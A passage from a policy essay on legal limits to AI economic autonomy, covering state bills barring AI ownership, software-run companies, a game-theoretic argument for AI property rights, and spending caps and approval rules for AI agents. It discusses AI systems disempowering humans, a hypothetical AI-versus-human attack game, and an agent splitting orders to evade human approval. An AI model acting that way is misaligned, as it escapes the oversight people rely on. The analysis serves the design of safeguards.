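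Similar limits would be harder to write for much of the economy. States already license doctors and therapists, so they can reserve certain acts for them without creating a new profession. Nobody needs a licence to decide where a company builds its next factory, which supplier it drops or how it invests its profits. A limit on AI autonomy in those decisions would first have to specify which people may make them, and company law mostly leaves that choice to the owners.

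## Barring AI systems from owning assets

Company law leaves most large economic decisions to owners, so an AI system that became an owner could make such decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, and Drago and Laine would ban it. Legislators in several American states have drafted bans, though mostly to stop people from blaming harm on their software.

### What an AI system could do with its own wealth

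An AI agent with $10 million could rent computing power to run more copies of itself, hire people for work that software can't do, and pay lobbyists. An agent that spends its employer's money can do the same things, but the employer can close the account. Nobody could do that if the agent owned the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves".

An AI owner could also save more than people do, since people spend most of their income and an AI system needs little besides computing power and electricity. Suppose that AI systems start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, that their holdings grow by 8 per cent a year, and that people's holdings grow by 3 per cent. The two will be equal after *t* years, where

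(1 ÷ 99) × (1.08 ÷ 1.03)^*t* = 1,

which gives *t* ≈ 97. If AI holdings grow by 20 per cent a year, it takes only 30 years. These rates are invented, and people with good AI advisers might invest just as well as an AI owner. But a lasting difference in saving could produce this result without any theft or fraud.

In the slower case, people's wealth would grow almost 18-fold over the 97 years, so few would feel robbed. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy produces. They also describe a worse outcome, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

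### Title, control and benefit

Ownership usually combines three things that the law can separate: title (being the legal owner), control (deciding in practice what happens to an asset), and benefit (receiving its income or using it). In many pension funds, trustees hold title, an investment manager has control, and retired workers benefit. An AI system that replaces the investment manager gains only control, but this lets it decide which companies the fund invests in and how the fund votes its shares.

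Reserving ownership for humans may not protect their influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

AI systems can't currently own property under American law because they lack legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. As a result, Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AI system is the property of the company that created it, anyone who makes a deal with it can refuse to pay, and its owner can take whatever it earns. But corporations have legal personality without being human, and they own property and make contracts in their own names. A legislature could give AI systems the same capacity by statute.

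The law is looser about who or what can benefit from assets than about who can own them. Ohio, like many American states, allows people to set up a trust for a purpose instead of a person, for up to 21 years. Someone could leave $1 million in such a trust to keep an AI model running. A human trustee would hold title to the money but would spend it for the model's benefit.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

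Representative Thad Claggett introduced *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. According to News From The States, he wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. Three of the bill's provisions relate to ownership.

- Section 1357.04 forbids AI systems to serve as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" within a legal entity, and makes any such appointment void.
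- Section 1357.05(A) denies that AI systems are legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including land, financial accounts and digital assets.
- Section 1357.05(B) attributes all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation.

Section 1357.05(A) only denies AI systems a legal status. It doesn't forbid anyone to let an AI system control property, so the ban is narrower than the word "controlling" suggests. A bank that lets a model move money continuously complies as long as it doesn't treat the model as a legal entity.

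The attribution clause in 1357.05(B) refers to "the person responsible", but one company may have developed an agent, another may operate it, and a bakery may have deployed it. If the agent earns $30,000 designing logos when the bakery isn't using it, all three could argue that the money is theirs. It is also unclear whether "attributed" means that the responsible person owns the money, owes tax on it, or is only accountable for how the agent got it.

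The bill's definition of AI adds to the uncertainty. It covers any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including software that follows fixed rules, so a tax calculator might qualify. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary for legislators, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but then never uses the term.

The bill names no agency to enforce these provisions and sets no fine. Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expects it to have no direct fiscal effect on the state. The bill's sanction is that a forbidden appointment has no legal effect, which matters only if somebody takes the appointment to court.

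Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's ownership ban, doesn't need it to stop people from blaming their software. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that it caused the harm autonomously. That law has no ownership clause. The case for Ohio's clause therefore has to rest on preserving human economic influence, which was not Claggett's aim.

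### Missouri, Idaho and Utah

Missouri's bills closely resemble Ohio's. The Missouri House of Representatives' summaries of *HB 1462*, from 2025, and its 2026 successor, *HB 1769*, both attribute an AI system's assets to "a human individual or a legally recognized organization" responsible for it. The summaries are almost identical, but the later one omits the phrase "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's owners pay for its debts. Courts could still hold parent companies accountable if, for example, they deliberately gave a subsidiary too little money to cover the harm it might do. Ohio's bill presents the same idea as a protection for parent companies, which owe nothing unless the injured person proves such an abuse.

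Idaho and Utah have enacted much shorter laws. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, land and bodies of water, among other things. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about AI systems accumulating wealth.

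| Text | AI as company officers | AI title to property | Who gets the assets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 469 | Barred | Barred | The person responsible for the system | In committee; not enacted |
| Missouri HB 1462 | Barred | Barred | A responsible human or organisation | Replaced by HB 1769 |
| Missouri HB 1769 | Barred | Barred | A responsible human or organisation | Not on the House floor by March 2026 |
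| Idaho's 2022 law | Not mentioned | Barred by implication | Not mentioned | In force |
| Utah's 2024 law | Not mentioned | Barred by implication | Not mentioned | In force |

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings, the last in November 2025, and the bill was still in committee in July 2026. It will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends at the close of 2026. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that a Missouri Senate committee heard a similar bill in March 2026. Missouri's session ended in May, and neither version appears to have become law.

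Legislators in other states have taken up the idea. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban on AI personhood, arguing that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September to confirm that AI can't be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

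Business groups have opposed the longer bills. TechNet, a technology trade association, testified against Ohio's bill, and the Missouri Chamber of Commerce told senators that unclear definitions could invite litigation. That complaint is reasonable given the wording of Ohio's attribution clause.

### Testing the ban on a fund, a company and a wallet

Suppose a retired teacher lets an AI system invest her $800,000 in savings. Ohio's ban on AI systems holding title doesn't apply, because she holds title and receives the income. The ban on AI managers covers only roles "within" a legal entity, and her savings account isn't one. Only the attribution clause applies, because an AI system manages the assets. If the person responsible for operating the system is the investment firm that runs it, the clause, read literally, would attribute her savings to the firm, and the firm's creditors might claim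 them. A court would almost certainly avoid that result by deciding that she is the person responsible. The clause would then have no effect, and the AI system would keep deciding how to invest her money.

A company run by software is harder to deal with. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law already lets a founder create one in four steps, using a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of business whose owners are called members.

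1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, under a clause that lets the company continue without members.

The program still owns nothing, since the company owns both the money and the program that runs it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018). He argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also thought governments couldn't detect them, partly because American states often don't know who controls the companies they register.

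Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes, which presuppose that a company has members. Under the model act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, and Bayern's method works only if an operating agreement can override that rule. Scherer doubted that judges would allow this. He may well be right about companies with no members, but the founder could instead set up two companies that own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

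The Ohio bill's ban on AI systems owning assets doesn't apply to Bayern's company. The bill defines a person as a human or any entity with legal personhood, so the company is a person and may own assets. The attribution clause assigns the assets to the person operating the program, which is the company itself. Only section 1357.04 might still apply, if a court found that the program serves in a role similar to a manager's. Even then, the bill doesn't provide a replacement manager or dissolve the company. The founder could also avoid that section by appointing a human manager whose contract requires him to carry out the program's decisions.

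In the third case, an AI agent holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. A key is a secret number that lets anyone who knows it move the coins. Ohio's bill explicitly covers digital assets, so the agent would not legally own the coins, and the law would attribute them to whoever is responsible for the agent. That would help a tax office or an injured customer sue that person. But if only the agent had the key, nobody else could move the coins, and if the person had deployed the agent anonymously, nobody would know whom to sue.

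So far, people have usually kept the ability to spend money given to AI systems. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. News reports described the gift as a payment to an AI, but the chatbot's developer, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet and could have spent the money at any time.

Existing law already prevents AI systems from holding title to assets, and a ban would not change who controls those assets. The ban may still be worth having as the early safeguard that Drago and Laine want, because repealing a statute takes a public vote. But a law meant to keep people in charge of wealth would need to require a human who can direct each asset and withdraw it from the software.

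### Who could enforce it

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recommends registration, control by natural persons, and decisions that people can read. Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood partly because they doubt that current AI systems are conscious, but a legislature could adopt their recommendations without deciding whether AI systems are conscious. Banks, company registers and courts already have some of the necessary powers.

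Banks are in the best position to enforce such a rule. American banks must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from every individual who opens an account. When a company opens one, they must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it and one human with significant responsibility for managing it. Bayern's company would therefore still have to identify a human manager, even though it would have no owner.

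However, the bank checks this manager's identity but doesn't check whether she makes any decisions. A company could pay her $200 a month to lend her name, much as the bank in the earlier example needed little more than its loan officer's signature. This happened on a large scale in the 1990s, when a few hundred residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held thousands of directorships in companies that many of them knew almost nothing about.

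Capping the number of companies one person can be responsible for would make it more expensive to run many companies with software. If the cap were 20, then 10,000 software-run companies would need at least 500 responsible people, any of whom could refuse an instruction or go to the police. Banks would need a shared register to enforce the cap, because a bank can't see how many other companies a person serves.

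The United States gave up most of its register of who owns and controls companies in 2025. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25 per cent of them or exercised substantial control, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. A US-formed company whose software made all the decisions would have had to name a human or leave the answer blank, which would have looked suspicious. It no longer has to report, and many states don't ask for the names of an LLC's members or managers when it registers.

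Britain has kept stricter rules. Every company there must have at least one human director, and in November 2025 Britain began requiring directors to verify their identities. These rules don't show who makes the decisions either, but they give investigators someone to question.

Cryptocurrency can bypass both banks and registers. Exchanges check identities when people convert coins into dollars, but an agent that pays for computing power directly in coins never has to use an exchange. Authorities can still seize coins if they obtain the key to the wallet. In 2021 the US Justice Department recovered about 64 of the bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, had paid to hackers, after investigators obtained the key. Seizing coins would be much harder if an agent kept its only key inside secure hardware.

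Civil forfeiture suits ownerless assets well because the government sues the property itself and doesn't have to find an owner. But the government must usually connect the property to a crime, and Ohio's bill doesn't make it a crime to let software hold assets. Legislators could borrow from unclaimed-property laws, under which American states take over bank accounts that their owners have abandoned. If no human came forward within a year to take responsibility for an AI-held account, the state would keep the money. That would give the founder of a software-run company a good reason to stay involved.

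### The case for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein think that a ban would make people less safe. Their argument is about AI systems that have their own goals and that people can't reliably switch off, but that aren't strong enough to defeat humanity without risk. They think today's systems are too weak to fit this description. They argue that the law gives such a system no reason to cooperate, since it lets the system's owner delete it or take everything it earns.

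The model is a game between AI systems and humans, each treated as a single player. Each player can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Each cell of the payoff table lists the AI systems' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

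If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored the other. Legal penalties wouldn't deter the AI systems, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

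A right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans still make the AI systems work for them but treat them less harshly. The AI systems get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by attacking, and humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they leave the AI systems alone. But if a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AI systems the 1,000 they would get by attacking and still keep 3,000 for themselves. The AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because every improvement leaves humans with less.

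Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3 for every completed exchange, such as a vaccine formula in return for computing power. Enforceable contracts make it better for both sides to keep the bargain, since otherwise each would do better by taking the goods and giving nothing in return. A single trade yields far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could gain from an attack.

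AI systems need property rights for contracts to work, since a contract is worthless to a party that can't keep the proceeds. They also need the right to sue people who damage them or their property. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, because an AI system could use them to gain power quickly or in secret. They also argue that property makes punishment possible, because a court can only fine an AI system that owns something. The law could stop recognising an AI system's property if the system used its wealth to become more dangerous to people.

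### Weaknesses in the model

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades. That isn't always true. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade is worth

3 ÷ (1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.999, this comes to 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better no matter how long the trade could last. The sum is the same if neither side discounts future gains but each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and larger trades would make peace easier to sustain. But in this calculation, peace depends heavily on both sides expecting to stay useful to each other for a very long time.

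Peace also isn't guaranteed when trade is worth more, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still its best response. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting AI systems legal rights would signal people's peaceful intentions. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That evidence comes from trade between people, who can't copy themselves as AI systems can.

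The biggest uncertainty is whether people would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to do every economically valuable task more efficiently than people, but they argue that people could still have a comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do to perform it. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work.

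The argument fails if AI systems are short of something that people need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage, either. An AI system won't pay a person more than it would spend to do the job itself, so if computing power becomes cheap enough for it to do an hour's maintenance for 50 cents, no one will earn more than 50 cents for that work.

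### Peace with a shrinking human share

Even if Salib and Goldstein are right about peace, property rights could speed up gradual disempowerment. In their example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. Under such a split, humans could end up with anything from 40 to 60 per cent.

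If AI systems have used their property to become stronger and would win with 95 per cent probability, they can expect 76 per cent from fighting and humans can expect 4 per cent. A peaceful split is still better for both sides, but it leaves humans with between 4 and 24 per cent. Humans may be richer than before if the economy has grown enough, but they would have lost most of their influence without being attacked, which is what Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent.

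Salib and Goldstein's model also doesn't show who receives the human share, because it treats humanity as one player. AI systems would buy computing power from the people who own data centres, and someone with no chips, land or useful skills might gain nothing from the trade. A ban on AI systems owning assets keeps wealth in human hands, but everything the systems earn goes to the people and companies that own them, who may be very few.

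Fines may be less effective than Salib and Goldstein hope. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Claudio Zucca analyses AI personhood as a form of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide a business among many of them, each with very little money. For example, a drone delivery company with $10 million could pay a victim $5 million after a crash. If it splits into 1,000 entities with $10,000 each, the victim can collect only $10,000. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Denying AI systems the right to reproduce wouldn't prevent the splitting, because their human owners could do it.

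A legislature could test part of Salib and Goldstein's idea without letting AI systems own assets. A human trustee could hold a fund that pays for computing power for an AI system's own projects as long as the system keeps its agreements. The system would risk losing that funding if it broke an agreement, and the law could cap the size of the fund. Salib and Goldstein might answer that an AI system has little reason to rely on a fund that people can empty, so the trust would work only if courts enforced it against the people who set it up. Ohio's attribution clause could prevent even this experiment, because it might treat the fund as belonging to whoever deployed the system.

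## Restricting AI participation in markets

Kulveit and colleagues also want to restrict AI participation in markets, but they don't specify which markets or what kind of participation. A ban on AI ownership of property would still let an AI agent buy, sell, set prices and sign contracts for a person or company that legally owns everything involved.

### Which activities matter most

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms already make some decisions in trading, logistics and product recommendation. By common estimates, high-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, account for about half of US share trading. A law that barred all software from markets would immediately halt much of that trading.

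An AI system that acts for an owner can do at least four things in a market.

- It can trade shares, bonds and currencies. Most of this trading moves existing assets between owners and has little direct effect on what the economy produces, although whoever ends up with the shares can vote them.
- It can buy goods and services, which helps to decide what companies make and which suppliers survive.
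- It can set prices, and so influence who can afford what.
- It can sign contracts, some of which commit the owner to buying land, labour or electricity for years.

Purchases and long contracts matter most for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of American GDP. If AI agents choose what households and firms buy, production will follow the agents' choices wherever their instructions give them discretion. Prices matter too, but a large retailer's software may change a million prices overnight, so people can approve only the pricing policy, not each change.

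Deals with no person on either side are the most worrying. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies speed up by automating their work and preferring to deal with other automated companies. Eventually these companies supply one another in a closed loop and have no business reason to protect people. A legislature could start small by restricting only large contracts between two AI agents.

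### Access, approval and caps

Lawmakers could restrict AI agents' participation in markets in three ways. An access rule would let an agent into a market only if it had an identity and a responsible principal, meaning the person or company it acts for. An approval rule would require a person to confirm any transaction above a threshold. A quantity cap would limit the total value of agents' unsupervised transactions, or their share of all transactions.

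Under an access rule, an injured seller knows whom to sue, but nobody is required to make a decision. An approval rule gives a person a veto over large purchases. A cap on the share of purchases that agents make without supervision could go further and preserve some dependence on people. If the cap were 20 per cent by value, a company that spent $100 million a year would need people to approve at least $80 million of it, and would need more of their time as it grew.

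The cap would limit "the scale of unsupervised AI spending", which *Gradual Disempowerment* only proposes to measure. The paper doesn't define "unsupervised", so a company could claim that its board supervised all of its AI spending by approving the annual budget. A usable definition might count spending as supervised only if a person had approved the particular purchase, or a plan that named the goods, the supplier and the maximum price.

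The effect of a cap also depends on how the law measures value. A trading program that buys and sells $1 million of shares 1,000 times a day has a daily turnover of $1 billion, five times the value of a $200 million contract to build a factory. A cap on turnover would therefore fall mainly on trading, which probably matters less for what the economy produces. A better law would cap spending on goods, services and new investment separately, and count only the net change in a trader's holdings.

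An economy-wide cap would be harder to run because no single company controls total spending. The government could issue a fixed quantity of permits for unsupervised spending and let companies trade them, as some governments do with carbon emissions. The permit price would then act much like a charge on AI use.

### Controls on algorithmic trading

Financial regulators have the most experience with software that spends money on its own. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, applies to investment firms whose algorithms decide details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human intervention. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* specifies what these firms must do.

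1. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it by an established method. Someone designated by senior management must authorise its first use and every substantial update.
2. Before each order goes out, the firm's software must check the price, value and volume against preset limits. It must also count how often a strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
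3. While the algorithm trades, staff must monitor it in real time.
4. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. This is called kill functionality.

People therefore approve the algorithm and monitor it, but they don't approve its individual trades. The restart requirement comes closest to requiring human participation, because trading stops after a set number of repetitions unless somebody restarts it. But the firm chooses that number and can make it very large.

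The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on total credit or capital. It must also reject orders that exceed size limits, individually or "over a short period of time", or that look like duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

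The limits and the reports do not work if people ignore them. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the problem before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule.

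American regulators have also extended licensing to people who design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* refers brokers to the requirement that these people register. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, can bar registrants from the industry for misconduct. Legislators could create a similar register for people who configure large purchasing agents.

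### Contracts that no person has read

Outside finance, American law supports AI participation in markets. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review, which fits today's AI agents well. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

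These laws require almost nothing of a human at the time of the deal. According to UETA's official commentary, the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine. Under the commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, although courts may have to reconsider this if agents become able to act autonomously. UETA protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. For example, a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 may be able to cancel if the agent gave her no chance to correct the error.

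As agents get more freedom, the main dispute could become whether their actions can be attributed to their owners. If an agent orders the wrong machine, its owner may deny having authorised that kind of purchase. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) suggests that linking an agent to a verified legal identity could provide evidence that it made the contract for a particular principal. That would make contracts between agents easier to enforce, which would probably lead to more of them.

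Contract law could also support an approval rule. The Uniform Commercial Code already makes many contracts to sell goods for $500 or more unenforceable without a signed record, but an electronic signature is enough. A legislature could require a person's own signature above some higher sum. Sellers would then check for the signature before shipping, because without it they might be unable to make the buyer pay. But a company could leave its agents' contracts unsigned and withdraw from those that turned out badly. To prevent this, the law could let only the other party withdraw from the contract, and fine the company whose agent had acted without approval.

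### Signed mandates for agent payments

In September 2025 Google and more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a way to prove what a person authorised. It uses mandates, digital records that a user signs with a cryptographic key so that others can detect any later change.

If the shopper is present, the agent fills a cart and she signs a mandate for those exact items at that price. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, stating what the agent may buy, the most it may spend and when the permission expires. The agent can then make any purchase that meets these conditions without asking her again. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and her bank that an agent was involved and whether she was present. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, announced in January 2026, can use the same mandates.

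For an approval rule, the signed cart is much better evidence than a log the company could edit. The payment mandate could also help measure unsupervised spending, since it separates purchases the user confirmed from those the agent completed alone. But the protocol is voluntary, and a manager could sign an intent mandate to keep the warehouse stocked for a year at up to $5 million. Every later order would then carry valid proof of her authority.

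### Fifty orders of $400

Suppose the law requires a person to approve any purchase above $500, and a company's AI agent needs to buy 50 laptops at $400 each. A single order would cost $20,000 and need approval, but the agent could avoid this by placing 50 separate orders. It might do so without being told to evade the rule, if it has found that small orders go through faster.

The law could close the gap by adding a threshold on total spending, as in the credit-limit example, or by treating linked orders as a single order. The table shows when a person would first have to approve an order.

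| Rule | All 50 orders in one day | One order a day |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per order | Never | Never |
| $500 per order and $2,000 a day | Before the 6th order | Never |
| $500 per order and $5,000 in any 30 days | Before the 13th order | Before the 13th order |
| $500 for all linked orders together | Before the 2nd order | Before the 2nd order |

A limit on total spending over a longer period catches more of the agents that spread out their orders, but an agent that placed one order a week could buy all 50 laptops within a year without ever spending more than $2,000 in 30 days. The limit still restricts unsupervised spending to about $60,000 a year in this case.

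The rule on linked orders is the strictest, but it has to define which orders are linked. Orders for the same product from the same seller are easy to connect. If the agent bought 50 different parts of one machine from 50 sellers, only someone who knew what the parts were for could connect them. The rule could also link unrelated orders, such as laptops that two departments needed in the same month.

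American banks have dealt with the same trick for decades. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add up a customer's transactions on the same day if they know that one person is behind them. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A similar offence would be hard to apply to an AI agent, because a prosecutor would have to prove that some person intended the split. Adding up the transactions regardless of why they were split avoids that problem.

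Daily totals add costs for businesses that make many small purchases. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 routine purchases a day, averaging $60. The $500 threshold affects none of them, but the $2,000 daily total lets only the first 33 go through without approval. If someone spends 2 minutes reviewing each of the other 167, the work takes more than five and a half hours and costs about $223 a day at $40 an hour. A manager could instead approve each further $2,000 as a block. Covering the day's $12,000 would take five approvals, which at 10 minutes each would cost about $33. Block approval seems better, provided that the manager can see what the money is for.

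### Who could enforce a limit

Exchanges are the easiest place to enforce limits on AI agents. Only members can send orders to an exchange, so a firm is responsible for every order. MiFID II requires members to flag algorithm-generated orders and identify the algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the companion standard for trading venues, also requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders.

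Card networks and banks could enforce spending totals nearly as well, because they can refuse a payment before the money moves. They would easily notice 50 payments of $400 on one card. But they usually can't see what the customer bought, and an agent that enters a saved card number looks like its owner unless it presents a mandate. A company could also split its agent's spending across five cards, or have it pay some of the total by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, so that each card or account appears to be within the limit.

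#### Identifiers for agents

Adding up an agent's spending requires a way to recognise the agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. They suggest that financial institutions could ask for an ID when an AI system makes a large transaction. Agents without IDs could still take part, but services could limit how fast they act. At one order an hour, the 50 laptop orders would take about two days. Asking for IDs only for large transactions would leave the same gap as the $500 threshold, because a $400 order isn't large.

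The identifier also has to refer to the right thing. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a hash of their model weights, a short code computed from those weights, so the hash can't distinguish them. An identifier for each instance can, but an agent could create 50 sub-agents that each buy one laptop. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would link each sub-agent's ID to its parent's. They admit that users could break such links by copying their instructions into a new session by hand, and that people could lend their IDs to others.

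A spending limit should therefore apply to the combined spending of all the agents acting for a person or company. This requires linking each agent to its owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this identity binding and compares it to a car's licence plate. A shop wouldn't need to know the owner's name if a trusted intermediary kept it and released it only when necessary, for instance in a lawsuit. But separate systems would still have to recognise the same owner. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. If each shop issued its own local identifiers, it could add up its own sales to a company's agents but not their purchases elsewhere.

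A combined total would require a record of everything a person's agents bought, which could expose that person to theft and government surveillance. The law could avoid much of this intrusion by exempting households. Companies already keep accounts of their purchases, which tax inspectors can ask to see.

Identifiers could also provide the statistics for a cap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests summaries based on identifiers could show governments how much agents operate in high-risk settings. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose separate channels for agents' traffic, which would produce separate transaction data. Services could attract agents by making these channels faster and more reliable than the pages people use. The researchers warned in early 2025 that this might soon become harder, because agents that could use ordinary websites well would have less reason to switch.

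#### Amazon and Perplexity

A court case has since shown how hard it can be for a platform to make agents identify themselves. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, while the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

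Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. It reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

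The court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for shopping with an agent. But McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, and Ropes & Gray note that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused Amazon's next request on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

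The ruling gives some support to an access rule because it identifies a human principal behind the agent. It also removes one way to make developers label their agents, at least for software built like Comet. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, but IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents bind the customers who use them, not companies like Perplexity. Amazon has little to gain from suing its customers.

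Platforms also have their own reasons for excluding agents. Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to block software that has no "eyeballs" to see its advertising. Amazon itself has offered a feature that buys from other retailers' websites for its customers. If the law left enforcement to platforms, they might admit their own agents and exclude their competitors', which would not preserve human influence. A legislature that wants agents to identify themselves should put the duty on developers and deployers, and require platforms to apply the same conditions to every agent.

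### Market stability and human influence

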